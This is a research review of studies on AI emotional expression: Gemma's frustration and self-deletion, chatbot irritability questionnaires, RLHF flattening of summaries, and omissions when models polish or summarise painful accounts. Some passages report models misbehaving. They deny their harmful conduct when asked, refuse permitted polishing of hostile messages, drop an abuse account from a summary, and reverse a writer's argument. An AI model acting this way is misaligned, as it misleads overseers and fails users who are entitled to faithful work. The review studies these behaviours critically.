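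Shah came closer to checking this in *gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion* (2026). Shah extended the rejections to 20 rounds and told Gemma it could use a command to delete itself if it became too frustrated. Gemma used the command in 49% of puzzle conversations. Shah then trained it on 1,868 examples in which a frustrated reply was replaced with a calm one, usually one that Gemma had written to the same question without the rejections. After that, Gemma never used the command on puzzles and rarely did on other questions.

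The side effects were mixed. Gemma now refused 87% of a set of harmful requests, up from 49%, although Shah had trained it only on calm replies. Calm and harmlessness seem to be connected, though here the increase in refusals followed training for calm. The model also got better at resisting misleading hints on multiple-choice questions, from 65% to about 71%. But on another test, distracting arguments swayed it 14 percentage points more often. Shah suspects that calm training may teach a model to engage with a user's framing when it should push back.

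### When pushing back counts as frustration

The 0-to-10 scale has trouble with pushback as well. These are some of the highest-scoring replies to WildChat questions after repeated neutral rejections:

| Model | Score | From the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | "I've now stated multiple times that I don't know" |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | "the radius would need to expand violently" |
| Grok-4.1 | 6 | "Drop the pretense and explain what you mean" |
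| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | "profoundly frustrating and completely unacceptable" |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8 | "I am EXTREMELY frustrated with this" |

A user asked Claude and Grok about a "De Monsa rule" that neither could identify. Claude refused to invent an answer, and Grok accused the user of trying to manipulate it. GPT-5.2 used the word "violently" while explaining that the figures in a geometry problem could not be right, and the judge apparently mistook the word for a sign of emotion. *Model Drama*, a blog post drafted with AI help, objects that the scale treats competent disagreement as distress.

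The objection is fair for these replies. It doesn't overturn the main result, because they are the most extreme of about 800 WildChat replies per model, and Gemma's behavior was unmistakable. But the objection would matter a lot to a developer who used such scores to choose training data. Claude's reply, which refuses to go along with a repeated wrong, is probably the closest in the table to a justified complaint, and training for low scores would discourage it. The researchers themselves doubt that near-zero emotional expression is the right goal.

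Shah's experiment with insults points to the same weakness. When it received messages such as "Are you stupid?", Gemma started to blame the user ("your continued negative input creates a conflict"), and its frustration score levelled off earlier and lower than it did with neutral rejections. Shah interprets this as the insult giving the model someone to push back against. If so, anger at an offender can replace the self-blame that makes up most of Gemma's frustration score, and a falling score might sometimes mean more accusation.

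### Four chatbots fill in a questionnaire

Teferra and other psychiatric researchers had chatbots rate their own irritability on three questionnaires designed for people: the Brief Irritability Test, the Irritability Questionnaire and the Caprara Irritability Scale (University of Toronto, *New Publication in npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). Each chatbot answered them once under ordinary conditions and once after prompts meant to irritate it. The researchers classed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as having strong guardrails, and Grok-3-mini and Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral as having weak ones.

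After the provocation, scores rose in the two models with weak guardrails and fell in the two with strong ones. GPT-4o's scores fell to zero on all three questionnaires. Nous-Hermes had a relative change of +1.56 on the Brief Irritability Test. If that means the change divided by the starting score, its score rose to more than two and a half times the starting value. Teferra and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms "invert the natural irritability response".

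Comparing four chatbots can't establish that guardrails caused the difference. The chatbots come from four developers and differ in size, design, training data and intended personality, and any of these could explain why two of them became less irritable. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001), which means it is unlikely to be due to chance, but doesn't show what caused it.

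None of the four was a base model either, so there was no "natural" response to compare the others with. A language model without safety training might not become more irritable when provoked, even though people tend to. The base models' continuations of Gemma's transcripts showed only mild frustration on average.

The rejection tests don't fit the guardrail explanation well either. Grok-4.1, a later model from the developer of Grok-3-mini, very rarely showed high frustration, at the same rate as Claude and GPT-5.2. Gemini, a mainstream commercial assistant that also has safety training, was among the models that expressed the most distress. These results come from different model versions and a different test, so they don't refute Teferra and colleagues, but they aren't what a ranking of the models by guardrails would predict.

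### GPT-4o's zero

In the Brief Irritability Test, people rate how often five statements, including "I have been grumpy" and "I have been feeling like I might snap", were true over the past two weeks. *Irritability and Social Media Use in US Adults* scores each answer from 1 ("never") to 6 ("always") and adds them up, so the lowest possible total is 5. *Improvements in Stress, Affect, and Irritability* averages the scores instead, so the lowest possible result is 1.

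Some researchers number the answers from 0 to 5, as in *A cross-sectional analysis of the relationships between anxiety sensitivity and youth irritability*. On that scale, GPT-4o would score zero by answering "never" five times. The researchers might also have recorded a zero if it refused to answer or replied that an AI has no feelings. It's unclear from the abstract which of these happened. The difference matters because a refusal is missing data and doesn't measure irritability.

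A program with no experience of the past two weeks could also reasonably answer "Never". Oddly, though, GPT-4o scored above zero before the provocation. Perhaps the hostile prompts led it to give a stock statement about not having feelings. Training could well have caused that, but the effect would be on how the model describes itself.

Two studies give good reason to distrust such descriptions. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about things chatbots do, such as refusing too readily or adding unwanted disclaimers. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models understated their harmful conduct when asked about it directly, and in some tests denied it almost every time. Neither study focused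 on irritability, but models that deny other faults may also deny being irritable.

### The model's temper and the tenant's

Both experiments measured a model's own irritation, which is a different thing from its ability to put someone else's justified anger into words. The Brief Irritability Test was a poor choice for studying anger in any case, since it overlaps very little with anger even in people. *Gemma Needs Help* did test anger separately, by having an AI auditor interrupt, patronise and misrepresent the models for up to 20 rounds. But the auditor had instructions to avoid role-play and to look for anger from the assistant itself. (Gemma scored highest for fear, depression and frustration, but not for anger.)

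That design suits a developer who wants to know whether an assistant will lose its temper with customers. It doesn't test whether the assistant can write an angry letter for a tenant in her own voice. Like a good solicitor, a model could be impossible to provoke and still write her a scathing letter.

Weak evidence suggests that the two abilities are related. *Gemma Needs Help* cites Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that models tended to make emotionally negative text more neutral and that Gemma preserved the negative emotion most often. One family of models is not enough to show that volatile assistants preserve negative emotion more faithfully when they write.

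A direct test would be easy to run, because Gemma 3 27B and its calmer copy differ only in training on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles. Researchers could ask both models to rewrite the tenant's letter. If the calmer copy dropped the accusation or the deadline more often, then training a model to show less frustration of its own would be one cause of flattening, even without harmlessness data.

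## Summaries of painful accounts

When a model summarises somebody's painful account, that person usually never sees the summary, so they cannot object if the worst part is missing. Someone who asks an assistant to polish their own message can put back a sentence it cut. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) reports that preference optimisation narrows the emotional range of summaries. The paper attributes this to the KL penalty, which its own numbers make hard to believe, though the narrowing itself may be real. Historians and psychologists who checked summaries against testimony and life stories found a different problem, that the summaries left out whole events, which a measure of emotional tone can miss.

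### The training objective

Krasitskii and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They kept only source texts with a clearly positive or negative sentiment, so that any loss would show. Each model first learned from example summaries through supervised fine-tuning. RLHF then adjusted it to make this quantity as large as possible:

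$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

- $x$ is a source text, and $y$ is a summary that the model writes of it.
- $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that summary.
- $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the summary.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, in this case the fine-tuned model as it was before RLHF.
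- $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many texts and summaries.

The two logarithms cancel out when both models give a summary the same probability. The average difference between the logarithms, over the model's own summaries, is the KL divergence. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more.

The team did this training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also clips each update so that no single step changes the model too much. They trained other copies with DPO, which has its own $\beta$ that likewise keeps the model close to the reference.

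### A narrower emotional range

A separate program scored the sentiment of each summary, and the researchers calculated how much the scores varied across the dataset, a measure they call sentiment variance. They also used ROUGE-L, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary.

| Training | $\beta$ | Sentiment variance | Variance lost | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
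| Supervised only | – | 0.210 | – | 35.8 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | 12% | 36.2 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | 42% | 36.8 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | 65% | 37.1 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | 20% | 36.1 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | 28% | 36.4 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | 33% | 36.7 |

Every version trained on preferences had a narrower range than the fine-tuned model. The size of the loss is less clear. Krasitskii and colleagues report a 30–40% loss for PPO, but none of the three PPO rows falls in that range. Variance also exaggerates the change because it squares the distances between scores. At the middle setting, the typical distance from the average score shrank by about 24%.

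Human raters also found the summaries more neutral after RLHF. Three annotators rated 50 pairs, and the average score fell from 3.4 for the fine-tuned model to 2.1 for the RLHF model, with lower scores meaning more neutral. Their agreement was reasonable (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The test is small, but it's the best evidence in the paper that something was lost, because it doesn't depend on a sentiment program. In the paper's illustration, a fine-tuned model calls a situation "deeply concerning", while the RLHF model gives a neutral statement of fact instead.

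None of this is specific to anger. The variance would fall even if the summaries lost all their delight and kept all their anger. A summary can also report anger without sounding angry. "A tenant accuses her landlord of ignoring three reports of mould" would probably score as fairly neutral, yet it includes both the wrong and the person responsible.

### Why the KL penalty is an unlikely cause

The KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, which was the more emotional of the two in Krasitskii and colleagues' experiment. They argue that the penalty suppresses emotional words because these are rare and unpredictable, but under the formula a rare word incurs no penalty as long as the model uses it as often as the reference does.

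The mathematics makes the problem plainer. For a given reward model, the formula has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each summary by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose the reward model scores a bland summary 0.2 points above a furious one. With the penalty $\beta$ at 0.05, training should multiply the odds of the bland summary over the furious one by $e^4$, or about 55. With $\beta$ at 0.20, the factor should be only $e$, or about 2.7. A reward model that scores furious summaries lower should therefore cause the most flattening when the penalty is weakest, but the paper reports the most flattening when it is strongest.

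As $\beta$ grows, sentiment variance should rise back towards the fine-tuned model's 0.210 and ROUGE-L should return towards 35.8, but both move further away. The DPO rows show the same pattern. One odd result might mean that training stopped short of the ideal solution, but here the whole table trends in the wrong direction. Reversed labels would produce this pattern, and a fault in the code that estimates the penalty might too, but nothing in the paper shows whether either is the cause.

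Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) got the expected result on the same collection of Reddit posts in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had models write ten summaries of each post and measured how much the wording varied among them. For the small model Gemma-2B, standard RLHF cut the variety score from 0.40 to 0.21. When they raised the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.075, variety went up and the reward score went down, as they should if the penalty keeps the model near its reference. This doesn't directly refute the sentiment figures, because variety of wording isn't emotional range, but it does show the penalty having the opposite effect on a closely related measure.

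### The 82% figure and the proposed fix

Krasitskii and colleagues divided the training signal into three parts (the reward, the KL penalty and PPO's clipping) and estimated how much each part raised or lowered the probability of emotional words. The claim that most needs correcting is that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative attribution on these words.

| Part of the objective | Share pushing down | Share pushing up |
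|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 82% | 18% |
| PPO clipping | 75% | 25% |
| Reward model | 58% | 42% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so 82% appears to be the share of the KL penalty's own influence that pushed emotional words down. It doesn't mean that the penalty caused 82% of the suppression, because a part with a tiny influence overall could have the same figure.

The same team had already published a breakdown of the causes for what looks like the same experiment. *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, June 2026) attributes 62% of the total suppression to the KL penalty, 28% to the reward and 10% to clipping. Its results are hard to reconcile with those in the August paper. At the same three penalty settings, it gives sentiment variances of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44, which are on a different scale from the August figures. The June paper defines variance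 as the spread within a text rather than across the dataset, which might explain the difference, but another of its tables gives 0.121 for RLHF, the same value as in the August paper.

The two papers also differ on how Hungarian compares with English. In the June paper, Hungarian summaries have a narrower range than English ones (0.40 against 0.54). In the August paper's table, they have a wider range (0.175 against 0.121), although the paper's text still describes Hungarian as more suppressed. The researchers used machine translation to make the non-English versions, which could account for part of any difference between languages.

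Even if the 62% figure were reliable, it would be hard to explain. The penalty should push a word down when the model has begun to use it more than the reference does. If the penalty mostly pushed emotional words down, something else must have been pushing them up, and the June attributions do show the reward favouring both positive and negative words. But then the finished summaries should have been at least as emotional as the reference's, and they were less emotional.

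The proposed fix weakens the penalty only for emotional words. It multiplies $\beta$ by $1-\gamma$ for those words, so a $\gamma$ of 0.3 makes the penalty 30% weaker. Sentiment variance rose from 0.121 under standard RLHF to 0.158 with $\gamma$ at 0.3 and 0.167 with $\gamma$ at 0.5, while ROUGE-L fell by at most half a point. The annotators' average recovered from 2.1 to 2.9.

Krasitskii and colleagues describe this as an 18.2% and a 21.7% reduction in drift, but those percentages don't match the table. RLHF had removed 0.089 of variance, and the fix restored 0.037 and 0.046 of it, or 42% and 52% of the loss. Dividing by the fine-tuned model's 0.210 gives 17.6% and 21.9%, which is close but still doesn't match. The fix may well work, perhaps better than they report, though nobody has yet explained why it would.

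The remaining evidence is a reported loss of emotional range after preference optimisation, supported by a small human test. The cause is unknown, but it can't be harmlessness training, because the added training was for better summaries. A rater may prefer the calmer of two summaries simply because summaries are meant to report. If ordinary preferences about good writing are enough to make a text less emotional, then an unemotional summary from a commercial chatbot is poor evidence that safety training removed the emotion.

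### ChatGPT and five Holocaust testimonies

Jan Burzlaff, a historian of Nazi Germany at Cornell University, asked ChatGPT to summarise five testimonies that Holocaust survivors had recorded in 1995 in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut. He published the results in the journal *Rethinking History* in 2025.

One of the survivors, Luisa D., was seven when she fled into the Polish forests in 1942. When she was extremely thirsty, her mother cut her own finger with a stone and spread the blood on Luisa's lips, according to ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can't Handle Holocaust Stories*. ChatGPT left this out. In the publisher's press release, Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, Burzlaff says of the summaries, "Essentially it ignored the extent these individuals suffered on an emotional level."

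Leaving an event out is a different fault from softening it. In the tenant's letter about mould, "my son has been poorly" softens the harm, but a careful reader could still ask how poorly. If the letter never mentioned the boy, the landlord would have no reason to ask about him, even though every sentence could be accurate and even forceful.

Scores for emotional tone don't reliably show what a summary leaves out. A summary that called Luisa's ordeal "heartbreaking" but left out the blood would probably score as more emotional than one that plainly stated what her mother did, though the second would tell the reader far more. Survivors don't always use emotional language either. Samuel W. remembered receiving 25 lashes in a concentration camp: "I did not groan, not even once." A German officer praised him for it, and Samuel W. told the story without visible emotion. A flat summary would match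 his tone, but according to ScienceBlog, ChatGPT missed the psychological complexity of a man whose tormentors beat him and then complimented him.

A habit of looking for common themes could explain ChatGPT's omissions, including the detail about Luisa's mother, without any training against painful content. A summary has to drop most of a testimony, and a person writing to the same length would also lose a great deal, though perhaps not that detail. ChatGPT tended to sort the accounts into themes such as "childhood in hiding" and "wartime trauma", which Burzlaff's students praised as efficient. A single act by one mother doesn't fit neatly under either theme. Jacobo B.'s testimony would be even harder to sort, because his memories jumped between Kraków, the forests of Eastern Europe and the Austrian Alps.

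Burzlaff concludes that AI "lacks the ability to capture human suffering", but five testimonies and one chatbot are weak evidence for so broad a claim. The chatbot might have included the blood if it had been asked for the moments that mattered most to each survivor. Burzlaff was arguing for the value of historians' work, and the omission of Luisa's mother is a good example for that purpose. It can't show what safety training did, because there was no base model for comparison.

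Historians have also found softening in accounts that models write from scratch. In a chapter of *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), Todd Presner's lab at the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that models randomly leave out or play down critical information, avoid politically charged terms, and recast atrocities as stories of redemption. The lab calls this recasting an "optimism bias" and gives "resilience" and "beacon of hope" as typical wording.

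That is close to the charge that models turn protest into optimism, although the chapter gives no rates. Presner's lab attributes this mainly to prediction itself, because a model that reproduces the most typical way of telling a story will smooth away dissent and contradiction. If that's right, a base model should do it too. Public writing about the Holocaust contains plenty of hopeful endings for a model to learn from. But the models were writing their own narratives and had no survivor's wording to soften, so the findings don't directly apply to summaries.

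### Life stories in five to seven sentences

The most detailed check of summaries against real accounts is *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026), by computer scientists and psychologists at Columbia and Northwestern universities. It used 154 interviews, averaging about 3,500 words each, in which Americans described the chapters of their lives. Three small open models, two Llama and one Qwen, summarized the interviews. Three psychology researchers who already worked with the interviews (a doctoral student and two undergraduates) read eight of them in full and judged the models' summaries of them.

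The researchers found that summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. A summary of another stated a father's dramatic murder matter-of-factly. One woman had talked at length about being molested as a child, but the summaries of her interview didn't mention it. The researchers also noticed a general shift towards overly positive framing that didn't match what people had said.

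The reviewers at first thought the summaries covered the whole interview, but the models had seen only the part about life chapters. The team removed the comments affected by this misunderstanding and still found the complaint common. However, eight interviews are too few to estimate its rate reliably.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the missing molestation was "possibly due to safety-related post-training". That's a reasonable guess, since developers train models to be very cautious about sexual content involving children. It would be a serious side effect, because a rule meant to prevent abuse would remove a victim's own account of it. But it doesn't explain why the models also left out the brother's death, since a death in the family is not a forbidden subject. A general tendency to drop painful events would explain both omissions, but the team didn't test either explanation.

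The prompt is another strong possible explanation for the cheerfulness. The models had to write five to seven sentences on the question "How does this person find meaning in life?" and then list the person's core values. Someone answering that question about the tenant would write about her devotion to her son and might never mention the landlord. The themes the models named most often were resilience, family and personal growth, which are natural answers to such a question. Asking instead what had happened to each person, and who was responsible, would show how much of the cheerfulness came from the instructions.

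A pair of summaries that the team published illustrates the shift. Both describe a woman who said she'd had a "very happy childhood". The human-written one also mentions her parents' money troubles, her two brothers' severe health problems, and a job she turned down because the training overwhelmed her. The one from Llama-3.1-8B leaves out all of these hardships. It describes a "happy and relatively simple childhood" and a career in which she excelled, and it lists gratitude, resilience and contentment among her themes. The model didn't invent the happiness, which was in the woman's own account, and the human-written summary is much longer.

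On automatic measures across all 154 interviews, the changes differed by group. The summaries made the language significantly more pleasant for white men, and they altered men's emotional expression more than women's. The models got the same instructions for every interview, so the prompt alone can't easily explain the group differences, though the interviews themselves also differed. Many of the shifts were small, and the team accepts that some of these models may be good enough for practical use.

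Some of the errors went in the opposite direction. One summary described a man's entire life as revolving around addiction, although he had done well at school before becoming addicted for reasons connected with his family. Omitting those causes makes him look solely responsible, much as the talk of "family lifestyle" shifted attention from the landlord to Awaab Ishak's parents.

Another summary made an interviewee sound angrier than they had in the interview. A Black participant had described growing up in Black communities with little positive contact with white people, and a model summarised this as "hatred for white people". Training that only softened what people said would not produce that summary. It also harms the speaker in a way that softening doesn't, because it turns an account of their circumstances into a prejudice, and a reader who never sees the interview has no reason to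 doubt it.

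## Writing assistants that polish angry messages

Someone who asks an assistant to polish a message sees the result before sending it and can restore anything the assistant removed, if they notice. When the small model Llama-3.1-8B polishes hostile comments, it removes most of the hostility but largely keeps the signs of distress. A Qwen model given the same request changes very little. The result also depends heavily on how the request is worded. A polished text can gain emotional words while losing its accusation.

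### Two comments that end up alike

In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) measured how much a reader can still tell about a writer after a model polishes the message. They gathered 33,841 short English texts that people had rated or labelled for qualities such as toxicity, politeness, distress and strength of emotion. Most were tweets, online comments or requests, and the texts rated for distress were written reactions to news stories. They then gave each test message to three Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B with the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning."

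For each quality, Chen and Chen trained a language model called RoBERTa-large to predict the human rating from the text, then used it to score every test message before and after polishing.

The paper's opening example is a pair of comments that people rated 0.17 and 0.89 for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained reader scored the originals 0.33 and 0.93. After Llama polished the comments, the reader scored the milder one 0.04 and the hostile one 0.01. The reversed order means little because both scores are close to zero. More importantly, the reader no longer detected hostility from either writer.

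Changing "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs" removed the insult, but it also removed the person who will cause the trouble. A toxicity score can't describe that second loss. A similar change to the tenant's letter about mould would remove both the insult "parasites" and the accusation "you left my son to breathe it".

### Hostility fades more than distress

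Chen and Chen summarise the loss as retention, which compares how well the reader's ranking of the messages matches the human ratings before and after polishing:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{correlation with human ratings after polishing}}{\text{correlation with human ratings before polishing}}$$

For toxicity, Llama's polishing lowered the correlation from 0.830 to 0.345, or 42% of its original value. As a control, the researchers translated every message into German and back, using translation programs that aren't designed to improve writing.

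| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text changed | 10% | 25% | 36% | 21% |
| Toxicity kept | 94% | 76% | 42% | 92% |
| Politeness kept | 97% | 90% | 67% | 89% |
| Distress kept | 101% | 98% | 86% | 98% |
| Emotion intensity kept | 98% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Positive or negative sentiment kept | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

(For sentiment, the comparison uses classification accuracy scores in place of correlations. Figures above 100% mean that the reader did slightly better on the polished text.)

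The bottom row shows that the reader could tell positive tweets from negative ones as well after Llama rewrote them as before. This counts against the idea that polishing turns complaints into optimism.

Retention only measures the order of the messages, so a model that calmed every writer by the same amount would still score 100%. Chen and Chen therefore compared the levels too. After Llama's polishing, the reader scored the most toxic fifth of comments 1.88 standard deviations lower, but the least toxic fifth only 0.16 lower. Emotion intensity stayed close to the original levels. Distress rose by 0.27 standard deviations among the most distressed writers and by 0.61 among the calmest. This combination of less hostility and more distress resembles the shift from outrage towards sadness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, except that here a user had asked for an edit.

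The features Llama deleted help explain the difference. It removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any, repeated punctuation from 84% and intensifiers such as "so" or "extremely" from 65%. Style guides discourage all of these, and hostile writers use them heavily. Profanity alone had a correlation of 0.46 with rated toxicity. Distress depends less on such features. A copy-editor would have no reason to cut "He is in hospital", and the request had told the model to keep the meaning.

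These results are good evidence that polishing removes hostility more than distress, but weaker evidence about grief or moral anger. The distress ratings concern people reacting to the news, who may not have lost anyone. The 93% figure for emotion intensity combines angry tweets with fearful, joyful and sad ones, so it could hide a loss confined to anger. Nobody rated the messages for blame, the part of a grievance that the "drunk moron" rewrite lost.

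A reader can't easily make up for the loss by learning what polished text looks like. When Chen and Chen retrained their reader model on polished comments, its correlation with the toxicity ratings rose from 0.345 to 0.533, which is 39% of the way back to the original 0.830. Retraining should have recovered nearly everything if Llama had lowered the hostility of every comment by the same amount, but Llama had turned comments with very different levels of hostility into almost the same text. Telling another model that an AI had polished the message raised its correlation only from 0.19 to 0.21. People might do better, but the study had no human readers of the polished messages.

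Chen and Chen also measure how toxicity retention falls as more of the text is edited. Across fourteen combinations of model and request, each additional 10% of the text changed was associated with a drop of about 9.7 points. The line fits well overall, but the amount of editing can't be the whole explanation. Translation into German and back changed 21% of the text and lowered retention by 8 points, while Qwen2.5-7B changed 25% and lowered it by 24. The polishers were removing particular words, while back-translation, which isn't biased toward courteous prose, mostly left the hostility in place.

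Polishing makes hostile messages much harder to find. In a simulation where half the writers polished their messages with Llama, ranking by toxicity caught 73% of the most hostile writers who hadn't polished and 6% of those who had. This is a problem for moderation classifiers, but it may help a tenant get an angry complaint past her landlord's abuse filter.

### Messages that Llama refused to polish

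Llama refused to rewrite 7.5% of the comments in the toxicity set, nearly all of them among the most hostile or explicit in the set. The Qwen models refused at most 0.1% of any set. These refusals are the study's clearest evidence of harmlessness training, since nothing in the request itself would make a model decline. The 42% retention figure excludes the refused comments. Counting Llama's refusal as the message the reader receives lowers the figure to 31%.

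Chen and Chen write that the most extreme senders are "silenced instead of softened". That's too strong, because a writer who gets a refusal still has the original draft and knows the model objected. The tenant could delete her threat and try again. Softening is harder to spot, especially in a long letter she wrote while furious.

### Asking the model to keep the anger

Chen and Chen varied the request to find out how much of the loss came from it. One version asked only for corrections to grammar, spelling and punctuation, and another asked for a more professional message. A third told the model to preserve the writer's tone exactly, including "how angry, polite, sarcastic or distressed it sounds".

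| Request | Qwen3-14B: text changed | Qwen3-14B: toxicity kept | Llama-3.1-8B: text changed | Llama-3.1-8B: toxicity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the grammar only | 3% | 100% | 6% | 98% |
| Polish, keeping the exact tone | 2% | 100% | 37% | 64% |
| Polish, keeping the meaning | 10% | 94% | 36% | 42% |
| Make it more professional | 29% | 60% | 63% | 28% |

Llama kept between 28% and 98% of the toxicity signal, depending on the user's instruction. Its training was identical each time, so training can't be the only cause of a softened message. Llama kept nearly all of the signal when asked to fix grammar, which shows that it can pass on hostile text when the task is narrow enough. Even Qwen3-14B, which otherwise barely changed the messages, lost 40% of the signal when the user asked for something more professional.

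But the request doesn't explain all of the loss. Llama still lost 36% of the signal when the user explicitly asked it to keep the anger, and it rewrote just as much of the text as before. The cause could be a trained preference for courteous prose or a small model's difficulty with following a subtle instruction. Qwen3-14B followed the instruction by leaving almost everything alone, changing even less than it did when correcting grammar. That is a safe way to keep the anger, but it gives the tenant little of the help she wanted with her letter.

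Telling Llama to keep the tone also cut its refusals from 7.5% to 1.1%. If harmlessness training had simply taught the model to avoid anger, asking it to keep an angry tone should have increased refusals. Perhaps the instruction makes it clearer that the words are someone else's, but the researchers didn't test this.

Chen and Chen argue that no model can keep the meaningful roughness of a message and discard the rest without knowing more about the sender. The tenant still has an alternative to her original draft and the soft letter, because the firm version doesn't need to preserve her exact tone. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how AI systems decide consumer complaints, uses a prompt closer to what the firm version requires. It asks GPT-4o-mini for a calm and polite style but tells it to preserve every allegation, "including its strength and certainty". A model may not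 fully obey this instruction, but the instruction at least distinguishes insults from allegations.

Many people press a button instead of typing an instruction. Soumik, Hasan and Shahid (2025), in *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy*, tested the four buttons that Apple introduced in 2024, called Rewrite, Friendly, Professional and Concise. They took 40 texts for each emotion from each of two datasets and checked whether language models trained to detect emotions could still detect them after the texts were rewritten. One of these models, DistilBERT, detected the anger in every original angry text from the first dataset, but in only 60% of them after Professional and 40% after Friendly. On the second dataset, its accuracy on angry texts fell to about 17% after Professional and 20% after Friendly. Rewrite had a moderate effect and Concise hardly any.

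Apple's buttons also made emotions other than anger harder to detect. Two other detectors had recognised all the sad texts in the first dataset, but missed more than 40% of them after a Professional or Friendly rewrite. Surprise was even harder to detect after a Friendly rewrite, with one detector wrong about 90% of the time. Unlike Chen and Chen, the researchers didn't retrain their detectors on the rewritten texts, and retrained detectors might still have recognised some of these emotions.

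Soumik and colleagues see the loss as a benefit because it protects users from software that tries to read their emotions. *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026) also presents the softening as desirable, and proposes rewriting hateful comments as a complement to removing them. Both aims are reasonable, but a person who presses "Friendly" to tidy up a complaint may not share them.

### More emotional words, fewer opinions

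*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that models added emotional vocabulary to essays they edited, yet people who relied heavily on a model wrote more neutral essays. These two findings, which come from separate experiments, seem to conflict.

The editing experiment used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised them, and the researchers counted emotional words with a standard dictionary. Positive words became 37–54% more frequent and negative words 24–38% more frequent. When the students revised their own essays, the changes were typically under 5%. (Elsewhere the paper describes the models' effect as roughly a doubling, which overstates it.)

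In the other experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. Among those who had it generate much of the text, the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the group without a model. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use the model. People with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them, which could explain part of the difference.

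Both findings can hold even for a single text, because a dictionary of emotional words doesn't capture who did what to whom. "This heartbreaking situation has caused my family terrible distress" would score high without accusing the landlord of anything. The models' edits also cut pronouns by 40–60%, and an accusation usually needs a "you" and an "I" or "my". Removing small words can by itself raise the emotional score, because the emotional words then make up a larger share of the text. Chen and Chen found something similar in how writers come across to readers, with Llama making calm writers sound more distressed and hostile ones sound harmless.

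Some edits changed the writer's argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to revise for grammar, wrote the opposite, that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". A reversal like that would damage a complaint far more than lost emphasis would.

It's less clear that models make such changes even when asked for only light edits. The prompt that Abdulhai and colleagues call "minimal" told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which is not a request for minimal changes. The models also often received an expert's comments on the draft. By one measure, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5-mini changed the essays' meaning about three times as much with those comments as without them. Some of the apparent overreach probably came from following the expert's suggestions.

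The heavy users' own opinions are more troubling for anyone who expects writers to catch the losses. Compared with people who wrote without a model, they said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result.

### A breakup, rewritten

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, moved from arguments to personal stories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 of them, averaging 244 words, in which people described events in their own lives. One writer had just left school and broken up with a boyfriend who was also the main person they talked to. The original ends, "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying." GPT-5.4 turned this into "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying."

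GPT-5.4's rewrite leaves out nothing painful. The writer is still "absolutely broken", and it still "hurts so much". But the rewrite breaks up the run-on sentences, and van Nuenen argues that their breathlessness conveyed how overwhelmed the writer was. The new version sounds like somebody who has calmed down enough to explain. The loss of intensity is real but mild compared with the summaries that left out a brother's death, and GPT-5.4 had been asked to improve the story.

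Across the three models, emotional words relative to length rose by 14.4% on average, while contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. The stories also gained phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" and lost causal words such as "because" and "therefore". The loss of causal words matters most for a grievance, since "because" often connects an injury to whoever caused it. That loss is only an average, though, and in the breakup story GPT-5.4 added a "because" to explain why the couple had separated.

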